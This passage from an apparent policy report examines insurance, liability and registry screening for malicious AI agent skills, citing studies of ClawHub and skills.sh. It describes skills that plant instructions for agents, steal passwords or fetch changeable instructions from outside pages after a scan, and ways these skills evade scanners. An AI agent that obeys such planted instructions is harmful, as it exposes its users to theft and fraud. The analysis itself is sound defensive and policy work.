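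Claims are difficult when there is no conventional attacker. Many cyber policies are written for security events such as unauthorised access, but an agent can cause a loss while using access that its owner deliberately gave it. The poisoned invoice skill is an easier case because a thief wrote malicious code and stole credentials. If an honest developer's badly written skill led the agent to pay the same invoice twice, the insurer might say that no cyber event had occurred.

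Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* raises the question of who is liable when agents act without human instruction. A paper from the Casualty Actuarial Society treats it as settled that the law attributes an agent's actions to the person or company behind it. That identifies a possible defendant but does not show that the defendant was careless. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that courts could go further and extend to AI agents the rule that employers must pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. An insurer would have to price this liability very differently from a negligence claim.

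A single incident can also involve several insurance policies. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM with four AI scenarios, including payment fraud, a data breach and a faulty output that harms someone else. The report does not state which policy would pay for each. The ten-person firm could have to wait for payment while its crime insurer and cyber insurer dispute which of them is responsible.

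### New policies and what insurers require

Some companies now sell insurance specifically for AI. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL cover problems such as poor model performance and false outputs. Testudo has launched a policy for companies whose generative AI causes harm, according to S&P Global. Other insurers add AI to existing cyber or professional liability policies, usually with conditions or a lower payout limit, according to the Geneva Association, an insurance research body. A firm with $1 million of cyber cover might have only $50,000 for losses involving AI.

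AIUC links its insurance to a technical standard called AIUC-1. According to Fortune (2025), independent auditors try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and the premium depends on the results. Lower premiums could reward a vendor for adding a consent prompt even if no law required one. But an audit cannot cover a skill that the customer installs afterward. To price tool risk, an insurer would also have to restrict which tools the agent may load, or charge more for an unrestricted agent.

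Human approval is another condition, but it removes much of the reason to use an agent. Phil Dawson of Armilla says in The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026) that the "whole intent" of advanced AI is to substantially replace human oversight. A sensible compromise would require approval for payments and new passwords but not for reading a spreadsheet.

The greatest difficulty for insurers, as for vendors, is that many customers can suffer the same loss at once. If 100,000 firms each paid $119, an insurer would collect $11.9 million. In an ordinary year, 100 of them would lose $85,000 each, and the insurer would pay $8.5 million. A single bad update that hit 2,000 firms would cost it $170 million, more than 14 times the premiums. Insurers can reduce this risk with coverage limits and reinsurance, but they need to know how many customers use the same skill, and few customers keep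 a list of the skills they use.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI insurance policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates on incident data, standards and monitoring. For catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, it considers government support and a fund shared by developers. A poisoned invoice skill is a much more ordinary risk, so the industry should be able to insure it sooner, at least for firms that restrict which tools their agents can use.

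### Comparing the remedies

Because no screening is perfect, we assume that the registry's users would still lose $50,000 a year with screening, compared with $300,000 without it. We also assume that acting quickly on every report would cost the registry $5,000. Reputation aside, the registry would make these choices under different rules.

| Rule | Cost without screening | Cost with screening | Does the registry screen? |
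|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $15,000 | No |
| Liability for 5.5% of all losses | $16,500 | $17,750 | No |
| Liability for 5.5% of losses, but none if it screens | $16,500 | $15,000 | Yes |
| Full liability, but only for losses after a report | $5,000 | At least $15,000 | No, but it removes reported tools quickly |
| A public body pays for screening | $0 | $0 | Yes, if it is willing |

Liability after notice would cost registries little and is easy to justify, because the registry knows which tool to examine. EU law already moves in this direction. Such liability would help a firm whose copy of a tool updates after someone has reported that tool, but not one that loses its money before anyone complains. Its main weakness is that registries would tend to remove any tool that someone complained about, the same kind of over-removal that worried the court in *Zeran v. AOL*.

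A safe harbour earned by screening gives the registry a stronger reason to look for problems before anyone reports them, because screening removes all its liability, including liability for malicious tools that the scanner misses. Negligence law gives an author with little money a reason to take precautions in the same way. In the example, the registry will screen once its share of the losses exceeds 5%, compared with 6% under ordinary liability. Users would still bear the remaining $50,000.

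The effect of a safe harbour would depend on what counts as screening. If the standard required only an annual scan, a registry could buy the cheapest scanner and ignore the results. A better standard would test whether the scanner finds known malicious skills, and would cover updates as well as first releases. Someone would have to revise the standard often, because attackers can test their skills against the same scanners. Congress would also have to amend section 230, since a safe harbour does not benefit a registry that is already immune.

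Neither kind of liability will make a registry with $10,000 in the bank spend $15,000 on screening, because it can lose at most $10,000 by refusing. The usual solution is compulsory insurance, which many countries require for drivers. A solvent insurer then covers the harm, and the registry pays for the risk in advance. But the insurer must be able to observe how careful each registry is. If it charges them all the same premium, a registry gains nothing by screening.

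Requiring insurance from authors would be a mistake. Even a minimum premium of $200 a year on each of a million skills would total $200 million a year, and most volunteers would stop publishing. The requirement makes more sense for agent vendors and paid directories, which can spread the cost over their customers. If a vendor's policy cost $119 per ten-person firm, it would add about 4% to the $3,000 the firm pays each year. But the law would first have to make vendors liable, and insurers would have to offer the cover. A requirement introduced while insurers are still adding exclusions could shut small vendors out of the market.

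Public funding avoids the problem of shares because a government can buy any safeguard for which B is less than D. It suits work that helps every registry at once. If 20 registries each spent $15,000 on screening, the total would be $300,000, while a shared service that scanned each new skill once and sent the results to all of them might cost $60,000. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency already pays for maintenance and security work on open-source software that other people rely on.

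A public body may not know which tools matter most, and it can lose its budget after an election. It would also be paying for checks that benefit profitable vendors. A small charge on those vendors would be fairer than general taxation. For a vendor with 100,000 business customers, the whole $60,000 would come to 60 cents per customer.

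## How well registries screen tools

Since early 2026, security researchers have been searching public registries for malicious tools, and their results give some idea of what registries catch and miss. Most of this work concerns ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and most of it comes from companies that sell security products.

### Counting malicious skills

At the start of February 2026, the security firm Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. They posed as tools such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers, and most led the agent or its user to install a program that steals passwords. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and a Koi researcher validated every finding. By 16 February,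 ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824.

Another security company, Snyk, scanned all 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted up to 3 February, using a scanner that combines fixed rules with language models (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Report*). The scanner found at least one critical problem, such as hidden instructions or a suspicious download, in 534 skills. The researchers confirmed by hand that 76 skills were malicious, but they did not have time to review everything the scanner had flagged, so the true number was probably higher.

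*ClawdPwned*, a workshop paper at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, used a broader idea of harm. It checked 2,556 OpenClaw skills against a standard list of ten security risks in language-model software and identified 49 as likely malicious. One of them collects full credit card details and makes purchases by itself. Another helps its user manipulate Reddit votes from several accounts, which harms other people rather than the person who installed it.

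Later samples were much larger. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) says that the antivirus company ESET analysed about 900,000 skills for its report on the first half of 2026 and flagged about 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as directly malicious. In October, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), by Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal, reported 6,637 malicious skills among 35,878 that people and companies had submitted to the service. Of the malicious skills, 62% contained no malicious code, only plain-language instructions to the agent, so a scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss them.

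VirusTotal also found that only 90 of these 6,637 skills hid the harmful instruction from a person reading the file. A careful reader could have seen the instruction in most cases, although its author may have made it look routine. This somewhat supports the advice to read a skill before installing it, at least for people who can judge what they are reading.

Zenity runs skills in a contained environment and watches what they do. In August, it announced "dozens" of malicious skills and a free service that runs the same test (Zenity, 2026). MCP servers have received less attention. PC Gamer's *Welcome to the internet in 2026* (2026) reports that Island Technology found thousands of malicious GitHub repositories posing as skills and MCP servers, but these are repositories an agent might come across, not registry entries.

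### Why the counts cannot be compared

| Study | Sample | What counts as malicious | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | A researcher validated the finding | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 3 February | 3,984 skills ever on ClawHub | The scanner flagged it and a person confirmed it | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned*, 2026 | 2,556 OpenClaw skills | "Likely malicious" under a list of risks | 49 | 1.9% |
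| ESET, in Expert Insights, first half of 2026 | About 900,000 skills | ESET flagged it as directly malicious | Over 3,000 | 0.3% |
| VirusTotal, October | 35,878 submitted skills | VirusTotal's analysis classed it as malicious | 6,637 | 18.5% |

The highest share is more than 50 times the lowest, mostly because the studies measured different things. People often send a file to VirusTotal because they already suspect it, so its 18.5% probably overstates the risk from a randomly chosen skill. Snyk's 1.9% would have been higher with more time for manual review, and it matches the figure in *ClawdPwned* by coincidence.

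A single attacker can also change a study's count of malicious skills. Snyk counted a skill again whenever someone republished it under a new name, and one account had uploaded more than 40 skills that followed the same pattern. Researchers looking at the same attacks reached different totals. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* counted 386 malicious skills published between 31 January and 2 February, 45 more than Koi found in the whole registry.

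None of these figures measures harm. Snyk (2026) does not assume that every malicious skill led to a theft, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate download counts.

Koi, Snyk, ESET, VirusTotal and Zenity all have something to sell to people who worry about malicious skills, though that doesn't make their counts wrong. Koi published the name of every skill on its list so others could check it, and OpenSourceMalware traced its own batch to a server that Koi had also identified. The commercial interest is easier to see in how the counts are presented. The headline of Snyk's blog post includes "1467 Malicious Payloads", but 1,467 is the number of skills with any security weakness, including careless handling of passwords by honest authors. Snyk reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads further down the post.

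### ClawHub from January to June 2026

In January, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. Snyk reports that the registry had no security review and no code signing, which would have let users verify who had released a skill. New skills rose from under 50 a day in mid-January to more than 500 a day by early February. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes community registries in general as distributing skills "with minimal vetting".

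OpenSourceMalware reported that attackers published 28 malicious OpenClaw skills between 27 and 29 January and hundreds more over the following days. On 2 or 3 February, as press coverage spread, OpenClaw's creator added a feature for reporting skills, according to Secure Blink's *open claw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills*. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), published on 2 February, said VirusTotal had detected hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days.

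The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that OpenClaw then partnered with VirusTotal. According to the security vendor Penligent, ClawHub blocks skills that VirusTotal finds malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and rescans active skills daily. ClawHub also added a scanner called ClawScan. On 5 February, eight of Snyk's 76 confirmed malicious skills were still available to install, and OpenSourceMalware had already reported some that followed the same patterns.

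Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the registry's main defences, and found five malicious skills that it had not blocked. One account published two of them on 17 May, and both delivered programs that steal passwords from Macs. Both skills used a lure that Koi had documented in more than 300 skills in February. ClawHub's automated audit had given one of the two a "Pass", and the other had no verdict.

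A third skill escaped detection because its file was too large for many scanners to process. The software company JFrog had disclosed it in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May, with a clean result from VirusTotal. Removing it did not require sophisticated detection, because JFrog had already found the problem. If JFrog's disclosure reached ClawHub directly, two months of inaction would also have been hard to defend under the EU's rules for hosts.

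The remaining two skills were closer to fraud than to ordinary malware. One posed as a financial adviser and sent users to products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other got agents to pool cryptocurrency for the launch of a new token, on terms that favoured the operator. A scanner built to detect password theft is unlikely to flag either.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced a partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose analysis tool would examine every skill. NVIDIA and OpenClaw are also documenting what each skill does.

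The registry has tens of thousands of skills, and Unit 42 does not say how many it examined. The five missed skills it reports are therefore a minimum and can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Unit 42 is also not fully independent of Koi, because its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, now sells Koi's products.

### How far scanners agree

Three studies from 2026 compared scanners on the same skills and found little agreement. *Context Matters* (2026) examined 27,111 skills from skills.sh, Vercel's registry, that five scanners had all analysed. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them as malicious, but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one scanner, and just 33 were flagged by all five. A registry would block 31% of this sample if it acted on any single flag, but only about 0.1% if it required all five.

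*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners: VirusTotal, a set of fixed code checks, and SkillSpector, which was made for skills. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one. Agreement between any two scanners was barely better than chance, with no pair scoring above 0.082 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub classed as malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 7%. SkillSpector raised a concern about 75% of the skills that ClawHub classed as suspicious. VirusTotal's high rate is partly circular, because ClawHub uses VirusTotal to reach its verdicts. Still, the two scanners appear to check for different problems, so running both should catch more than running either alone.

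To find out which scanner is right when they disagree, *After the Party* (2026) compared ClawHub's three scanners with a reference verdict on 276 cases.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Listings on which the three scanners disagreed | 23,702 of 61,990 |
| Cases deserving a flag that a scanner caught | 22% to 61%, depending on the scanner |
| Flags that were correct | 51% to 75%, depending on the scanner |
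| Cases with no flag at all that deserved one | 24% |

These results may be less serious than they look, because a flag here usually means "suspicious" rather than "malicious". The scanner based on a language model labelled 22,862 listings suspicious and one malicious. A skill that deserved a flag may have been careless with passwords without being built to steal them. The 24% applies to the study's weighted pool of cases, so it doesn't show that a quarter of ClawHub's unflagged skills are dangerous.

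Snyk reports far better results for its own scanner. Its detectors for critical problems caught 90% to 100% of Snyk's confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills at skills.sh. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had found those malicious skills by reviewing what the scanner flagged, so it was bound to do well on them. Popular skills are also an easy test for false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that the result holds only for their test set and does not guarantee security.

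One recommendation is to hold back any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. In Snyk's sample, this would have required 534 reviews, or about 134 hours of work at 15 minutes each. At the same rate, reviewing all 35,600 skills with at least one flag in *ClawHub Security Signals* would take 8,900 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. Human review is therefore practical only if a registry limits it to the more serious flags and lets many other flagged skills through.

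### The harmless skill that reached 26,000 agents

In June 2026 AIR, another security firm, tested whether a skill could pass the usual checks and still leave its author in control of what agents did. AIR built a skill for designing web pages, placed it in a popular marketplace and advertised it on Instagram. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The skill collected only the user's email address.

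The figure of 26,000 comes from AIR, which sells security products. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) independently traced parts of the story through GitHub records, including the review that let the skill into a public collection. The file was still available there in late September, three months after AIR published its report.

The file itself contained nothing harmful, so the scanners were not exactly wrong to pass it. It referred the agent to a web page that AIR controlled and could rewrite at any time after the scan. Legitimate skills refer to outside documentation in much the same way, so a scanner could not easily flag this file without also flagging many useful tools.

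### What a check at publication misses

A scan checks a skill's files at one moment. The author, or an attacker who takes over the author's account, can change the files afterwards. The web pages the skill reads and the software packages it installs can also change without any change to the skill's own files.

The delay can leave users exposed for weeks. According to Zenity Labs, the copied skills on skills.sh turned malicious on 11 July and stayed up until 2 August. On the day they changed, the highest-ranked one was eighth on the site's list of trending skills. By August the group's install counters totalled more than 1.7 million, although one user can account for many installs.

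The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main public store for Python code. Outside researchers identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour, compared with 22 days for the skills. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison between an established package store and a skill registry, and it suggests that the community watching PyPI is much quicker. However, it involves only one attacker, and the packages contained the stealing program itself, while the skills contained instructions for fetching it. Downloads of both packages continued until 26 July despite the quick detection.

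PyPI and npm also don't let authors replace the files of a published version, so a company that has checked version 1.2 of a package can keep using exactly those files. Most skills have no fixed versions like this, so checking one copy gives little assurance about the next.

Rescanning skills after every change, or daily as ClawHub does, would catch altered files if the scanner recognised the problem, but it would not cover outside pages that skills read. Banning every skill that reads outside content would be excessive, because Snyk found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills and nine of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh do so. A narrower ban on skills that load their code or instructions from outside sources would have affected only 2.9% of ClawHub's skills, but 21% of the malicious ones. Anthropic already bans tools that tell Claude to fetch new instructions from outside sources, though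 only in its own directory.

### Who gets the scan

Some vendors scan tools only for certain customers. Firms on Anthropic's Team plan, for groups of two to 150 people, have had access to the company's marketplace of Claude add-ons since February 2026. In August Anthropic began scanning those add-ons for malicious code, but only on Enterprise plans, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), which cites Anthropic's help pages. Enterprise plans start at 20 seats, so a ten-person firm would have to pay for twice as many seats as it has employees, plus separate charges for usage.

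Customers on the Team plan also have less information to screen skills themselves. Novaknown reports that Team administrators can see the names of skills that employees create but not the files, and that the plan has no audit logs showing which skills ran. That makes it harder to follow Anthropic's advice to audit skills from less trusted sources. The only control these administrators can fully enforce is switching off skill creation for everyone.

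Anthropic's position has some merit. Scanning costs money, especially when a language model has to read each file, and large companies are more attractive targets and more willing to pay. But small firms are the customers least able to read a script, and once Anthropic has scanned a widely used skill, sharing the result costs little. Charging is easier to justify for a company's private skills, because each needs its own scan.

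Microsoft gives the same protection to everyone who uses VS Code, its free editor for programmers. According to Novaknown, Microsoft scans every extension in the VS Code marketplace for malware and signs it when it is published. If Microsoft later blocks an extension, the editor uninstalls it from users' machines. By contrast, after the removals from skills.sh, users still had to find and delete their own copies, as TechRadar noted. Microsoft's checks are not perfect either. Koi says it has tracked attacks through VS Code extensions as well as npm and PyPI packages.

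| Service | Who benefits from its malware checks | What happens to installed copies |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | All users | No automatic removal reported |
| Anthropic's add-on marketplace | Enterprise customers | No automatic removal reported |
| VS Code marketplace | All users | The editor uninstalls blocked extensions |
| PyPI | All users, with outside researchers finding much of the malware | Users must remove them |
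| npm | All users, again with help from outside researchers | Users must remove them |

The two package stores rely heavily on outside security companies, which scan new packages because their own customers use them, and then publish warnings that anyone can read. Skill registries are starting to get the same free help, but they are newer and have fewer people watching them.

### What prompted each safeguard

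The order of events suggests that publicity has done more than the law to improve screening.

| Safeguard | Date in 2026 | What seems to have prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's reporting feature | 2 or 3 February | News of the attacks |
| ClawHub's scans by VirusTotal and ClawScan | From February | Published research on the attacks |
| ClawHub's partnership with NVIDIA | 1 June | Not stated, but it followed four months of reports |
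| Removal of the copied skills from skills.sh | 2 August | A private report from Zenity |
| Anthropic's scan of add-ons | August | Probably demand from large customers |

Unit 42 says the findings published in February prompted ClawHub to start scanning. The timing makes this credible, although a company that publishes such findings has an interest in showing that they have an effect. Customer demand is the most likely reason for Anthropic's scan, because Anthropic sells it as part of an expensive plan.

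No account attributes any of these changes to a lawsuit or a regulator. The EU's Digital Services Act has required hosts to offer a reporting form since 2024, but ClawHub seems to have added one only when the attacks became news. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began in September 2026, after every change in the table. The law may have influenced companies in ways outsiders would not see, for example through their lawyers.

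Publicity is an uneven substitute. It led to a reporting feature within days when hundreds of malicious skills appeared at once, but JFrog's disclosure of a single skill in March apparently led to no action for two months. A small firm that loses $60,000 to an obscure skill would probably draw as little response. Researchers also tend to study registries with many users, so a less popular one may get neither the bad publicity nor the free security work.

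### Whether victims get their money back

Koi, Snyk, Unit 42 and Zenity do not report any victim who recovered money from a skill's author, a registry or an agent vendor. This is weak evidence that none did, because they were looking for malicious code, not legal claims. Some could not count the victims. A person whose password leaked may discover the theft months later and never connect it to a skill.

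Any successful claims might also go unreported. OpenAI's terms for individuals send most disputes to private arbitration, and companies often settle on condition that the amount stays confidential. Banks and insurers may have refunded some losses without recording that a skill caused them, though many of the malicious skills on ClawHub targeted cryptocurrency, where no bank can reverse a payment.

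The closest public case is still *Diep v. Apple*. Most of the claims failed even though the plaintiffs had a wealthy and easily identified defendant, which most victims of a free skill do not have.

### Disclaimers and the quality of screening

Companies with similar disclaimers have different safeguards, so disclaimers alone do not determine how much a company spends on safety. The official MCP Registry disclaims responsibility for the servers it lists and leaves scanning to others. ClawHub says its audits are "not a guarantee" and now runs several scanners on its skills. Anthropic gives both Team and Enterprise customers a disclaimer, but only Enterprise customers also get a scan, which Anthropic tells them "isn't a guarantee."

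A disclaimer therefore doesn't prevent a company from screening tools, and may even encourage screening if the company would otherwise fear promising too much. But these examples cannot show whether the same companies would screen more if they had to pay for what they missed. ClawHub improved its checks without any known change in its liability, which fits the idea that reputation can justify some spending on safety. It also began with no checks, as one would expect of a registry that bears almost none of its users' losses.

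None of the studies separates these effects. They count malicious skills or compare scanners, but don't record who would have been liable for a malicious skill that screening missed. A proper test would compare similar registries under different liability rules, or the same registry before and after a change in the law. Both are difficult because a registry usually serves every country from one website and applies the same checks to all of them. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, won't provide much of a test for free registries because most of them fall outside the rules. Researchers could learn more from agent vendors' own directories by recording how those directories screen tools now, and again after courts have decided whether listing a tool makes the vendor liable.
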